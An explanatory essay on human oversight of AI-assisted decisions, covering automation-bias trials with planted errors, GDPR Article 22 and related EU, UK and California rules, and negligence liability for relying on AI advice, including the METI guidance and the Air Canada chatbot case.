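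The trials since 2022 only partly support Green's view of reviewers. Physicians using CORA kept most of their correct answers when the tool was wrong. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning rejected most wrong diagnoses, but those who saw a ranked list accepted most of them. A policy that requires only "human oversight" could produce either result. This is a good reason to accept Green's demand for evidence before an agency adopts a tool, particularly since Gaube and colleagues have not yet shown that following their proposed framework reduces errors.

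Both sides focus on the people inside the organisation. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that research on human oversight usually neglects the person the decision affects. That person needs a chance to understand and question the decision, and may also be the best available checker. The appellant in the disability case would notice at once if a summary left out their hospital stay, so the agency could show them the summary before it decides. This would not work for everyone, because some people cannot read the summary or are too ill or frightened to challenge it.

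### What helps reviewers find errors?

**Independent information** has the most direct support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, and planted errors in three of the recommendations. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmark tests and a colour-coded (traffic-light) accuracy rating for each recommendation, averaged from the ratings of three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

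Because the physicians saw both aids together, the trial can't show which one helped. The ratings may also work less well on natural errors than on planted ones. If all the models lack the same fact, a false recommendation could get a green light, and the reviewer might then check it less carefully than if there were no rating. An office that uses such ratings should still tell staff which documents to open when the light is green.

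The original file is a caseworker's most independent source of information. Research summarised in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* found that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. The agency can make checking easier by having the tool open each cited page beside the summary. But Chanda and colleagues' results suggest that the caseworker also needs to look at pages the tool did not cite.

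**Judging before seeing the output** has produced less clear results. The physicians who used CORA had all recorded their own answers first, but they gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 decisions where CORA was wrong. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI gave either the first or the second opinion, and both orders improved diagnoses compared with ordinary references.

But recording a first judgment also shows where the reviewer and the tool disagreed, and therefore which cases deserve a second look. The agency could send those cases to a colleague who has seen neither answer. If reviewers see the AI's output first, many of these disagreements never appear in the record.

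Training did not protect everyone in the Pakistani trial, since all 44 physicians had taken the 20-hour course. The trial had no untrained group, so the physicians might have done even worse without the course. KAUST's talk announcement also mentions an earlier trial in which structured teaching about AI raised diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 percentage points. But a course that teaches people to get more from a tool does not necessarily teach them to notice when it is wrong, and could even increase their trust in it. Knowledge of the subject seems to help more reliably. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to get the rating right when the suggestion was wrong.

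**Time** is one of the conditions that Gaube and colleagues recommend, but none of these experiments compared reviewers who had more time with those who had less. The Pakistani physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes for each case and still followed errors, so haste cannot be the only reason reviewers miss them. Still, too little time can make a proper check impossible. If an office expects one person to approve 60 summaries in an eight-hour day, that person has eight minutes for each, which is not enough to read two consultants' letters and compare 23 dates. The manager should do this calculation before promising that a person reviews every case.

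**Seeded errors** are mistakes that an organisation plants in the work its reviewers check, to see whether they notice. Airport security services similarly use software to add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The medical trials planted errors to measure reviewers, but none tested whether doing so regularly makes them more alert. For now, the method is more useful for measuring reviewers than for improving their attention. If 1% of outputs contain errors, an office would have to examine about 5,000 to find 50 real errors, but it can plant 50 at once.

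Even then the result would be rough. If reviewers catch 20 of the 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 54%. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, including omissions, and somebody must remove them before they affect a decision. The office needs a separate check to find out how often reviewers overturn correct outputs. For example, a specialist could decide a sample of the overturned cases again without seeing the tool's answer or the reviewer's. With both rates and an estimate of the tool's error rate, the office can use the formula to see whether review is helping.

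Another recommendation is to give reviewers the **authority to refuse** the AI's outputs, but none of the trials varied this. The physicians were free to reject the AI's advice, and many still accepted errors, so authority alone does not help people notice mistakes. It matters once they have noticed one, because employees may approve an output they doubt if rejecting it means writing a long explanation, missing a target or asking a manager who always sides with the tool. An organisation can check for this by comparing how often its reviewers reject outputs with how often they find fault with the same outputs when their answers have no consequences.

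## When does the law treat a decision as a human one?

The law may treat a decision as made by an AI tool even when an organisation's reviewers have full authority to reject the tool's outputs. Under European data protection law, the rules depend on whether a person really decided. If nobody did, the law may prohibit the decision, or allow it only with safeguards such as a right to have a human look at the case. Those safeguards don't apply when a person decided, so organisations have an incentive to describe their reviewers as the decision-makers. If a careless review counts as a human decision, the affected person may have fewer rights than someone whose case nobody reviewed.

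### Article 22 of the GDPR

In 1978, France barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for rulings that assess human behaviour. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), the EU adopted a more general rule in 1995. Since 2018, the rule has been in Article 22 of the GDPR. It covers decisions about a person that are based "solely on automated processing" and have a legal or similarly significant effect. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's examples of similarly significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention.

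An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards. Decisions that use health data or other especially sensitive data also require explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest. An agency that let software refuse disability grants would in practice need a statute permitting it, because public bodies can rarely rely on consent.

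In guidelines issued in 2017, Europe's data protection authorities tried to close a loophole in the word "solely", which an organisation could use to avoid the rule by paying someone to click "approve". The guidelines require meaningful involvement, "not a token review". The best-known penalty did not test this requirement, because the regulator found that there was no reviewer.

On 17 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for suspending drivers automatically. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems had blocked accounts when they detected signs of fraud, such as unnecessary detours, or when drivers' customer ratings were too low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while blocked.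 The Dutch regulator relied on a "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the CNIL, the French data protection authority.

Uber has appealed. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also denies ever having automated permanent deactivations, according to a Reuters report published by Euronext. The appeal may therefore depend partly on what Uber's staff did, and when.

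The EU may also change the rule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise among the member states appears to have dropped this change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that the member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet agreed on its own. The existing Article 22 applies in the meantime.

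### When a score is the decision

Many organisations buy their scores from another company. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), dealt with SCHUFA, a German company that predicts how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman, named only as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some that she thought was wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it made no decisions itself, because its customers chose whom to lend to.

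The CJEU disagreed. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. Whether the score had a significant effect depended on how lenders used it, and the German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU therefore held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

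The Court was mainly concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score. The bank might have to explain it, but would generally not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The Court also confirmed that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, even if the person never objects. A credit agency in SCHUFA's position must therefore qualify for one of the three exceptions before it produces the score.

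Suppose a lender's loan officers refuse 985 of every 1,000 applicants who score below its cut-off. This looks like the pattern in the German case, but the refusal rate alone doesn't show how much the officers relied on the score. Without it, they might have studied each applicant's income and debts and refused most of the same people. To measure their reliance, one would need to know how many of the 985 they would have approved if the score had been higher. The CJEU did not have to work this out, because it relied on the German court's description of how banks behaved, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out.

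If the score determined the refusals, the agency made an automated decision each time it produced one. The lender's refusal needs a separate assessment. If its officers only confirm that the score is below the cut-off, the refusal is automated too. If they examine each application and sometimes lend despite a low score, the lender has a better case that people make the decisions.

The ruling gives no percentage at which a lender starts to draw strongly on a score. An agency may sell the same score to a bank that almost always follows it and a landlord who barely looks at it. The agency's legal position then depends on how its customers use the score, which it may not be able to see. The reasoning probably applies outside credit too, for example to a company that ranks job applicants for employers who interview only the top ten.

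### The right to an explanation

Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that the SCHUFA judgment did not settle how much an agency must tell people about an automated decision. The GDPR gives them a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase the CJEU interpreted on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22.

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit standing as insufficient. But according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. An Austrian court decided that Dun & Bradstreet owed her an explanation, and the court responsible for enforcing that decision asked the CJEU what the explanation had to contain.

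According to the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. One suitable method is to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, an agency might explain that two unpaid bills lowered a customer's rating and that she would have passed with only one. If one of the bills belonged to someone else with the same name, she would then know what to correct.

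A company cannot refuse to explain a decision simply by calling the information a trade secret. It has to show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. In May 2025, according to Rijo, an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

Explanations of this kind suit scoring formulas better than language models. An agency can change one input to a formula and see the new score. If it removes one sentence from a case file and asks a language model for a new assessment, the answer may differ for unrelated reasons, so the agency would have to repeat the test many times to learn whether the sentence mattered.

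### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

On 5 February 2026 the UK replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act also changes the law from banning these decisions with exceptions to permitting them with safeguards, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The new rules do not apply to earlier decisions.

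An organisation in the UK may now automate most significant decisions, but it must tell people about them, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Restrictions remain for especially sensitive data, including health data, so decisions on disability grants would still face tighter rules than those on ordinary credit applications. The corresponding test for law enforcement, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), refers to an "adverse" legal effect, whereas the general rule also covers favourable effects.

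The Act leaves the meaning of "meaningful" largely to guidance. In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft published on 31 March, the ICO expects the reviewer to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. The reviewer must have the discretion and authority to change the decision. They must also assess the case, taking into account the data and factors behind the decision, while they can still affect the result. The organisation should record how the reviewer was involved.

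Reviewers have to do this for every decision. If an officer checks one refusal in twenty, the other nineteen are still automated. Designing the system does not count as involvement because it happens before there is a case to decide, so a lender could not argue that its managers decided every application when they chose the cut-off score. An employee who only types an applicant's details into the system has not decided anything either.

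The ICO gives the example of a clocking-in system that flags an employee for repeated lateness. An HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning, which the ICO treats as a human decision. The example is not clear-cut, because the manager might only confirm that the system counted enough late arrivals, which adds little. Asking whether the clock was wrong, or whether the employee had a medical appointment, would also address whether the warning is fair.

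A draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) gives evidence that organisations already apply the idea inconsistently. The ICO's guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on the subject as "forthcoming", so some details are likely to change.

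### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates oversight even when a person clearly makes the final decision. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, including many used to select job applicants, assess creditworthiness or decide who receives public benefits.

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Article 14 explicitly mentions automation bias, and suppliers must enable these people to remain aware that they may rely too much on the system. Awareness is a modest requirement, given how often trained physicians followed planted errors.

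Article 26 requires user organisations to follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor how the system works and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they use such a system to make or assist decisions about people, they generally have to tell those people.

The division of duties makes sense because each party controls something the other does not. A supplier can show the source of a recommendation and provide a reject button, which the user organisation may have no way to add. The supplier cannot stop a manager from punishing employees who press the button, but the user organisation can protect them.

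The AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each output. A human on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene, may be enough. An organisation can therefore comply with the AI Act while making decisions that are solely automated under the GDPR, in which case it also needs one of the Article 22 exceptions. For certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, the AI Act normally requires at least two qualified people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

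The Act also exempts some systems that only perform a preparatory task, unless they profile people. It gives more weight to whether a task is preparatory than the CJEU did in the SCHUFA case, but a credit score would still not be exempt, because it is a form of profiling. A tool that puts the documents in a benefits file into date order might qualify, but one that rates how reliable the appellant is would not.

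Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision is not fully automated. A person can ask an organisation what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies if the organisation based the decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Someone appealing a refusal of benefits could therefore get an explanation even if a caseworker had signed the refusal.

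Most of these duties do not yet apply. The Council of the EU gave final approval to an amending law in June 2026, as EUbusiness reported in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review. The earlier date covers uses such as hiring and credit, and the later one covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 22 of the GDPR applies throughout, so a lender cannot wait until 2027 to check whether its loan officers are really making the decisions.

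### California's opt-out

California, by contrast, allows a business to let software decide. Its rules on automated decision-making technology require the business to notify people beforehand, explain its use of the technology on request and usually let them opt out. The business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. The rules cover significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare, and these duties apply from 1 January 2027, according to Rijo.

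The rules don't apply to a business if a person is sufficiently involved in the decision. The test resembles the British one, but failing it has different consequences.

| | UK draft guidance | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer must know | The system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Its capacities and limitations, and the risk of automation bias | How to interpret and use the output |
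| What the reviewer must be able to do | Change the decision before it takes effect | Disregard or reverse the output and stop the system | Make or change the decision |
| What the reviewer must actually do | Assess every decision and the relevant data | Oversee the system; approval of each output is not generally required | Analyse the output and other relevant information |
| What follows if this is missing | The safeguards for automated decisions apply | The supplier or user organisation may have broken the law | Notice, access and opt-out or appeal rights apply |

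A British or Californian business can lawfully use automated decisions if it gives people the rights the law attaches to them. For a business with thousands of simple cases, this may be more honest than employing reviewers who lack the time to examine them. The AI Act, however, requires proper oversight, and a business cannot offer an appeal instead.

### How could a regulator recognise a formality?

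Under the GDPR, an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it follows the data protection principles, so a regulator doesn't have to accept a promise that staff review every case. In 2019 the ICO suggested looking for reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and "cannot demonstrate they have genuinely assessed" its outputs, because their decisions may effectively be solely automated, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). Routine agreement isn't enough to show this by itself, because reviewers of a very good system should agree with it nearly all the time.

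An override rate is the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject. A rate near zero is a good reason to investigate, especially if other evidence shows that the tool often makes mistakes. If a tool is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers overturn only 1% of all its outputs, they miss at least nine errors in ten. But without an independent estimate of the tool's error rate, the regulator cannot tell whether a low override rate means that reviewers are inattentive or that the tool is accurate.

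A higher override rate doesn't prove that the review is good. The reviewer described earlier, who faces 1,000 outputs with 50 errors, corrects 20 of the errors and overturns 19 correct outputs, which gives an override rate of 3.9%. A reviewer who overturned 39 outputs at random would have the same rate but catch only about two of the errors. If a regulator demanded a minimum rate, organisations could meet it by overturning correct outputs.

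Small samples can also mislead, because if 5% of a tool's outputs are wrong, a perfect reviewer of 20 randomly chosen cases would find nothing to correct about 36% of the time. The regulator should count overrides of approvals and refusals separately. If a lender's officers often reject applicants with good scores but never approve anyone with a bad score, the overall override rate may look respectable even though the score decides every refusal below the cut-off.

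Overrides are harder to count for generative tools because a summary may contain no recommendation for staff to reject. In the disability appeal, the caseworker added the missing hospital stay to the summary before deciding. Comparing the original and corrected summaries would show that change, and doing so across cases would show whether staff usually corrected important facts or only punctuation.

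The time spent on a case can show that an officer did not review it. If an officer approves a refusal 40 seconds after first opening a 240-page file, the regulator can conclude that they did not read it, after checking that they had not read a paper copy or studied the file the day before. A long time proves less, because a file can stay open while the officer does something else. Even an officer who spends the whole time reading may accept the tool's mistake, as physicians in the Pakistani trial did.

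Logs can show who opened which documents, whether they did so before the decision took effect, and whether the system let them change it. They would expose an organisation that sent refusals at midnight and had staff "review" them in the morning. They cannot show what the reviewer thought, or even that a person did the thinking, because a log could look normal when the reviewer had used AI to do the work. Several contractors hired to grade answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading, according to a 404 Media report that McClune (2026) cites in *AI's human in the loop means you*.

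The AI Act's six-month minimum for logs may also be too short. The Dutch authority fined Uber in 2026 over incidents that began in 2018. An organisation that deletes its logs after six months may have no evidence to support its account when a complaint reaches the regulator.

Regulators can already use these records to choose cases and then question the reviewers about them, so McClune goes too far in complaining that nobody says exactly how to provide or enforce the oversight the AI Act requires. An officer who made the decision themselves should be able to say which evidence mattered and what would have changed their mind. Memories fade, so the regulator should choose recent cases and compare the answers with notes made at the time. It should also ask what happened the last time somebody overruled the tool, and whether the extra work counted against that person's targets.

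## When is the user liable for relying on AI advice?

A person harmed by a bad decision can sue whoever made it, even if the decision-maker followed an AI tool's advice. Unless a contract settles the matter, the claim usually depends on whether the decision-maker was negligent, which means failing to take the care the law expects.

### What negligence means

Suppose the appellant in the disability case had hired a solicitor, who used an AI tool to summarise the medical letters and did not read them. The summary left out the emergency hospital stay, so the solicitor never mentioned it, and the agency rejected the appeal because it was late. To win compensation for negligence, the client would have to establish five things:

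| Element | What the court asks | The solicitor's case |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Did the solicitor have to take care to protect this person's interests? | Yes, because the solicitor took on the client's appeal |
| Foreseeability | Could a careful solicitor have expected this kind of harm? | Yes, because summaries can omit important facts |
| Breach | Did the solicitor take less care than a reasonable solicitor would? | Probably, because a reasonable solicitor would have read the letters |
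| Causation | Would the client have avoided the loss if the solicitor had been careful? | Only if the agency would have excused the delay and awarded the grant |
| Damage | Did the client suffer a loss that the law recognises? | Yes, if the client lost months of payments |

The role of foreseeability varies by country. In American law, it helps decide whether the link between the breach and the injury is close enough, as Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*. In Japan, it is part of the test for negligence itself.

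A decision can turn out badly without being negligent, because the court asks whether it was reasonable at the time. According to METI, the level of care depends on how large the risk is, how serious the harm would be and what one can expect of a reasonable person in that occupation. American lawyers often express this weighing with the Learned Hand formula, named after the judge who set it out in 1947. A person is negligent if they omit a precaution when

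*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose reading the letters would take £60 of the solicitor's time, and skipping them creates a 1% chance of costing the client £12,000. The expected loss is £120, so the solicitor should read them. English courts weigh similar factors but don't apply the formula, as Berz (2026) notes in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*.

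The formula is less helpful when a person cannot check the AI. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, gives the example of a hospital tool that detects tumours from patterns no doctor can see. The doctor cannot confirm the result however long they study the scan, so *B* is effectively infinite and the doctor is arguably not negligent. Htin would put more of the duty on the hospital, which would be negligent if it assigned someone to oversee the tool without designing the work around what people can do.

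### The Japanese rule for supportive AI

METI's guidance on civil liability, published on 9 April 2026, addresses these questions. It followed discussions in a group of legal and technical experts chaired by Tadashi Otsuka of Waseda University, and about a month of public comment. The guidance interprets existing law, creates no new rules and does not bind the courts. METI wrote it partly because there were few court rulings to follow, and businesses had named the uncertainty as a reason to hesitate over AI.

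The guidance treats most current AI as supportive, meaning it advises a person who makes the final judgment or takes the final action. A tool is supportive if its functions cannot replace the person's judgment, if regulation requires a person to decide, or if its output could infringe somebody's rights unless a person checks it. Different rules apply to substitutive AI, which an organisation relies on without a person making the final judgment.

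Adopting the output of a supportive AI "does not, in principle, increase or decrease" the user's duty of care. The user is therefore not excused just because the AI recommended the decision, or liable just because they consulted it. The court compares the user's conduct with what a careful person in the same position would have done.

The same standard of care can require different actions once an AI has given advice, because a reasonable person would consider that advice along with the other facts. For example, if a tool flags possible bleeding on a brain scan, a careful radiologist has a new reason to look again.

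Users cannot always see the risk by looking at the output. In one of METI's cases, a clothing company's employee uses an AI-generated picture in the company's main online advertisement, unaware that it closely resembles a famous entertainer. Because nobody could compare every generated picture with every celebrity, METI suggests that the duty of care may include gathering information and taking precautions before using the tool. The lawyers Shirane and Yasuda (2026) conclude in *METI Publishes “Guidelines on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability”* that the company would probably be negligent even though it did not intend to copy anyone. The company would have a better defence if the picture resembled only a local celebrity or played a minor part in the advertising.

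### The lorry driver

In another of METI's hypothetical cases, a haulage company plans deliveries with an AI system that considers addresses, delivery times, vehicles and traffic. The system cannot observe road conditions directly, and its supplier has explained that drivers must check whether a road is wide enough and safe. The company tells drivers to follow the AI's routes as a rule, but has trained them to choose another road if the suggested one looks unsafe.

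The AI directs a lorry driver down a narrow road that is in poor condition and unfit for large vehicles. The driver hesitates but goes on because the schedule is extremely tight and a delay could bring penalties. The lorry runs off the road. The accident damages a customer's goods and delays the delivery, and the customer has to pay for replacements.

METI thinks the driver was probably negligent. Drivers can usually see that a large lorry should not enter a narrow road, and this driver could have turned back. The driver might have a defence if the danger had been so hard to detect that a reasonable driver would have continued. METI does not suggest that the tight schedule would excuse the driver.

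If the driver is at fault, the company is liable to the customer as the driver's employer, under Article 715 of Japan's Civil Code. METI reaches this conclusion even though the company had trained its drivers to avoid unsafe roads. If the company had ordered drivers to always follow the AI, the managers who gave the order might be negligent too, because they would have made drivers depend on a system that could not assess the road. A manager who tells caseworkers to accept every AI summary so that the office meets its targets could face a similar argument.

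### The attorney

In METI's attorney case, an attorney uses a research service that searches legal databases and writes analyses with a language model. The attorney enters the documents from a client's dispute and asks about the prospects. The AI cites several precedents in the client's favour and predicts that the client will probably win. This matches the attorney's experience, so the attorney pursues the maximum claim without looking up the precedents or considering a settlement. Several of the precedents do not exist, and most of the real ones do not support the client. The court dismisses the whole claim, and the client's losses include the attorney's fees.

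This AI's work is much closer to the professional's own than the route planner's is. METI still treats it as supportive, mainly because Japan's Attorneys Act restricts who may provide legal services for payment. The attorney owes the client a duty under both their contract and negligence law, but METI sees almost no difference between the two standards. Under both, the court compares the attorney with a reasonable attorney, who knows more than an ordinary person.

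According to METI, whether supporting precedents exist matters so much to a case that any attorney would have to research it meticulously. An attorney who relied only on the AI is therefore unlikely to escape liability, even if the AI's answer agreed with the attorney's experience.

The client would still have to prove that this carelessness caused a loss. If the other side had offered a reasonable settlement, the client could argue that a properly informed lawyer would have advised accepting it. If no settlement was possible and the client would have sued anyway, checking the precedents might have changed little. Courts can punish lawyers for false citations without deciding whether the carelessness caused the client a loss.

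### Should professionals answer for every error they miss?

One opinion in METI's study group was that courts should not automatically find a professional negligent for missing an AI's error. The reasons given were that AI now equals or exceeds professionals at some judgments, and that cognitive research suggests people pay less attention when they work with advanced AI. On this view, courts could instead ask whether the professional made sensible decisions about when and how to use the AI. METI records this opinion as a matter for further discussion.

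The experiments on automation bias make the opinion plausible, but it applies better to some mistakes than to others. A radiologist reviewing hundreds of normal scans has to stay alert for an abnormality that could appear anywhere. The attorney only had to look up a list of named precedents, which takes time but little vigilance. A court could therefore accept that attention declines and still find the attorney negligent.

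The opinion could also create a new duty. A professional who knows their attention will decline may have to plan for it, for example by reading the main documents before the AI's summary. Shirane and Yasuda expect the extent of users' duties to become clear only as courts decide cases.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt looked for flights on Air Canada's website after their grandmother died. The airline's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. According to the law firm Lerners, the words "bereavement fares" linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt booked a flight without reading that page and later learned from employees that the airline did not accept applications after travel.

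In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, ruled for the passenger. Air Canada had in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, according to Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability*. The tribunal found that the airline owed chatbot users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, as Thompson (2024) reported in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*.

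Unlike the attorney, who relied on an AI's advice, Air Canada used an AI to advise its customers, so the ruling does not show how carefully professionals must check advice they receive. It does suggest that the law expects less checking from a customer than from a professional, since Moffatt won without opening a link that would have exposed the mistake. In an email headed *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal scholar Hedley (2024) called the ruling a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially, so other courts may give it little weight.

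*Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 article by Sokol reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the health service in England, has received its first claims in which AI may have contributed to the harm. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, has received referrals about doctors misusing AI. None of this shows that a court has found a doctor liable.

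### How mock jurors judge doctors

Most malpractice cases settle privately or take years, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors in invented ones. In a study of more than 1,300 people, participants read about a radiologist who missed an abnormality and was being sued. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for a patient with bleeding in the brain:

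| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist missed the bleed, with no mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The radiologist and the AI both missed it | 50% |
| Both missed it, and participants learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found it, but the radiologist did not | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist's defence was clearly weaker when the AI had found the bleed and stronger when the AI had also missed it, especially if participants knew the AI's error rate. Participants in the first row read nothing about AI, so the study can't show whether jurors would blame a doctor for not using an available AI tool.

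Jurors' judgments also depend on whether the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's warning. In a later study of 282 people, the AI correctly flagged bleeding on a brain scan, but the radiologist wrongly concluded there was none. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI's warning, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after.

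The radiologist made the same mistake both times, so participants apparently gave credit for the extra effort. A hospital might adopt the double reading to reduce its legal risk, but the study does not show that a second reading would catch more bleeds. In the trial of the medical search system CORA, physicians recorded their own answers first and still abandoned many correct ones.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports a less dramatic result for cancer treatment. The participants were American and German members of the public and German physicians. They read about a patient with ovarian cancer who was harmed by a chemotherapy dose, then rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The Germans are a useful comparison because German courts rely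 heavily on independent medical experts and do not leave that question to a lay jury.

| Doctor's decision | US public (1,202) | German physicians (248) | German public (1,358) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Non-standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.16 | About 6.1 | 4.80 |
| Non-standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

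Americans rated the doctor 0.42 points more reasonable when the AI had recommended the dose given, whether or not that dose was standard. They therefore saw a doctor who gave the standard dose as slightly less reasonable if the AI had recommended something else. German physicians also judged a non-standard dose more favourably when the AI had advised it, while the German public made almost no distinction.

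Every group rated accepting and rejecting unusual AI advice about equally, which gives little support to some scholars' fear that negligence law would discourage doctors from following such advice. All the averages were above the midpoint of the scale, so none of the four decisions looked clearly unreasonable. Tacconelli and colleagues collected the answers in 2023 and 2024, and opinions may have changed as AI has improved.

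Jurors may also blame the AI, which cannot pay. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to divide fault for harms involving generative AI, such as a leaked manuscript or lost business data. Of the 190 whose answers passed the study's checks, 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one scenario. The researchers then explained that the AI was not a legal person and asked participants to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that supplied the AI.

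One participant first assigned 10% of the fault for the leaked manuscript to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Dividing the AI's share among the other three in proportion to their existing shares would have given the victim about 12% and the user 41%. The participant instead raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and lowered the company's to 30%. In a court that reduces compensation by the victim's share of fault, the victim would then receive $75,000 for a $100,000 loss instead of about $88,000.

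Such shifts were fairly common. In 71 (73%) of the 97 answers where participants had blamed the AI, the victim or the user ended up with more fault than before. Some increase is unavoidable unless the company takes all of the AI's share. By the stricter proportional measure, extra blame moved to the victim or the user in 26 of 95 answers (27%). A user who expects jurors to blame the AI may therefore receive part of that blame.

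All these participants answered alone, based on short descriptions. Real jurors hear experts and lawyers and discuss the case together, so the percentages do not predict verdicts.

### Blame for following and blame for refusing

A professional can face a claim after following wrong advice or after rejecting right advice. Htin describes the same problem for social workers who use risk scores. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override a score and a tragedy follows, and for enforcing bias if they follow a discriminatory score.

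The law requires a reasonable decision based on the information available, not necessarily a correct one. A doctor may reasonably reject AI advice that later proves correct, but jurors know how the case ended, which can make a reasonable refusal look foolish.

Cases in which a doctor rightly ignored a warning rarely reach a court. Berz illustrates the statistics with routine mammograms. Suppose 1% of women screened have breast cancer, and the test detects 90% of cancers but gives a false alarm for 9% of healthy women. Among 1,000 women, it will correctly flag nine and wrongly flag about 89, so only about 9% of those it flags have cancer. If an AI tool performed like this, a doctor who dismissed one of its alarms would usually be right. A jury that sees only the missed cancer needs to know about the false alarms to judge the doctor fairly.

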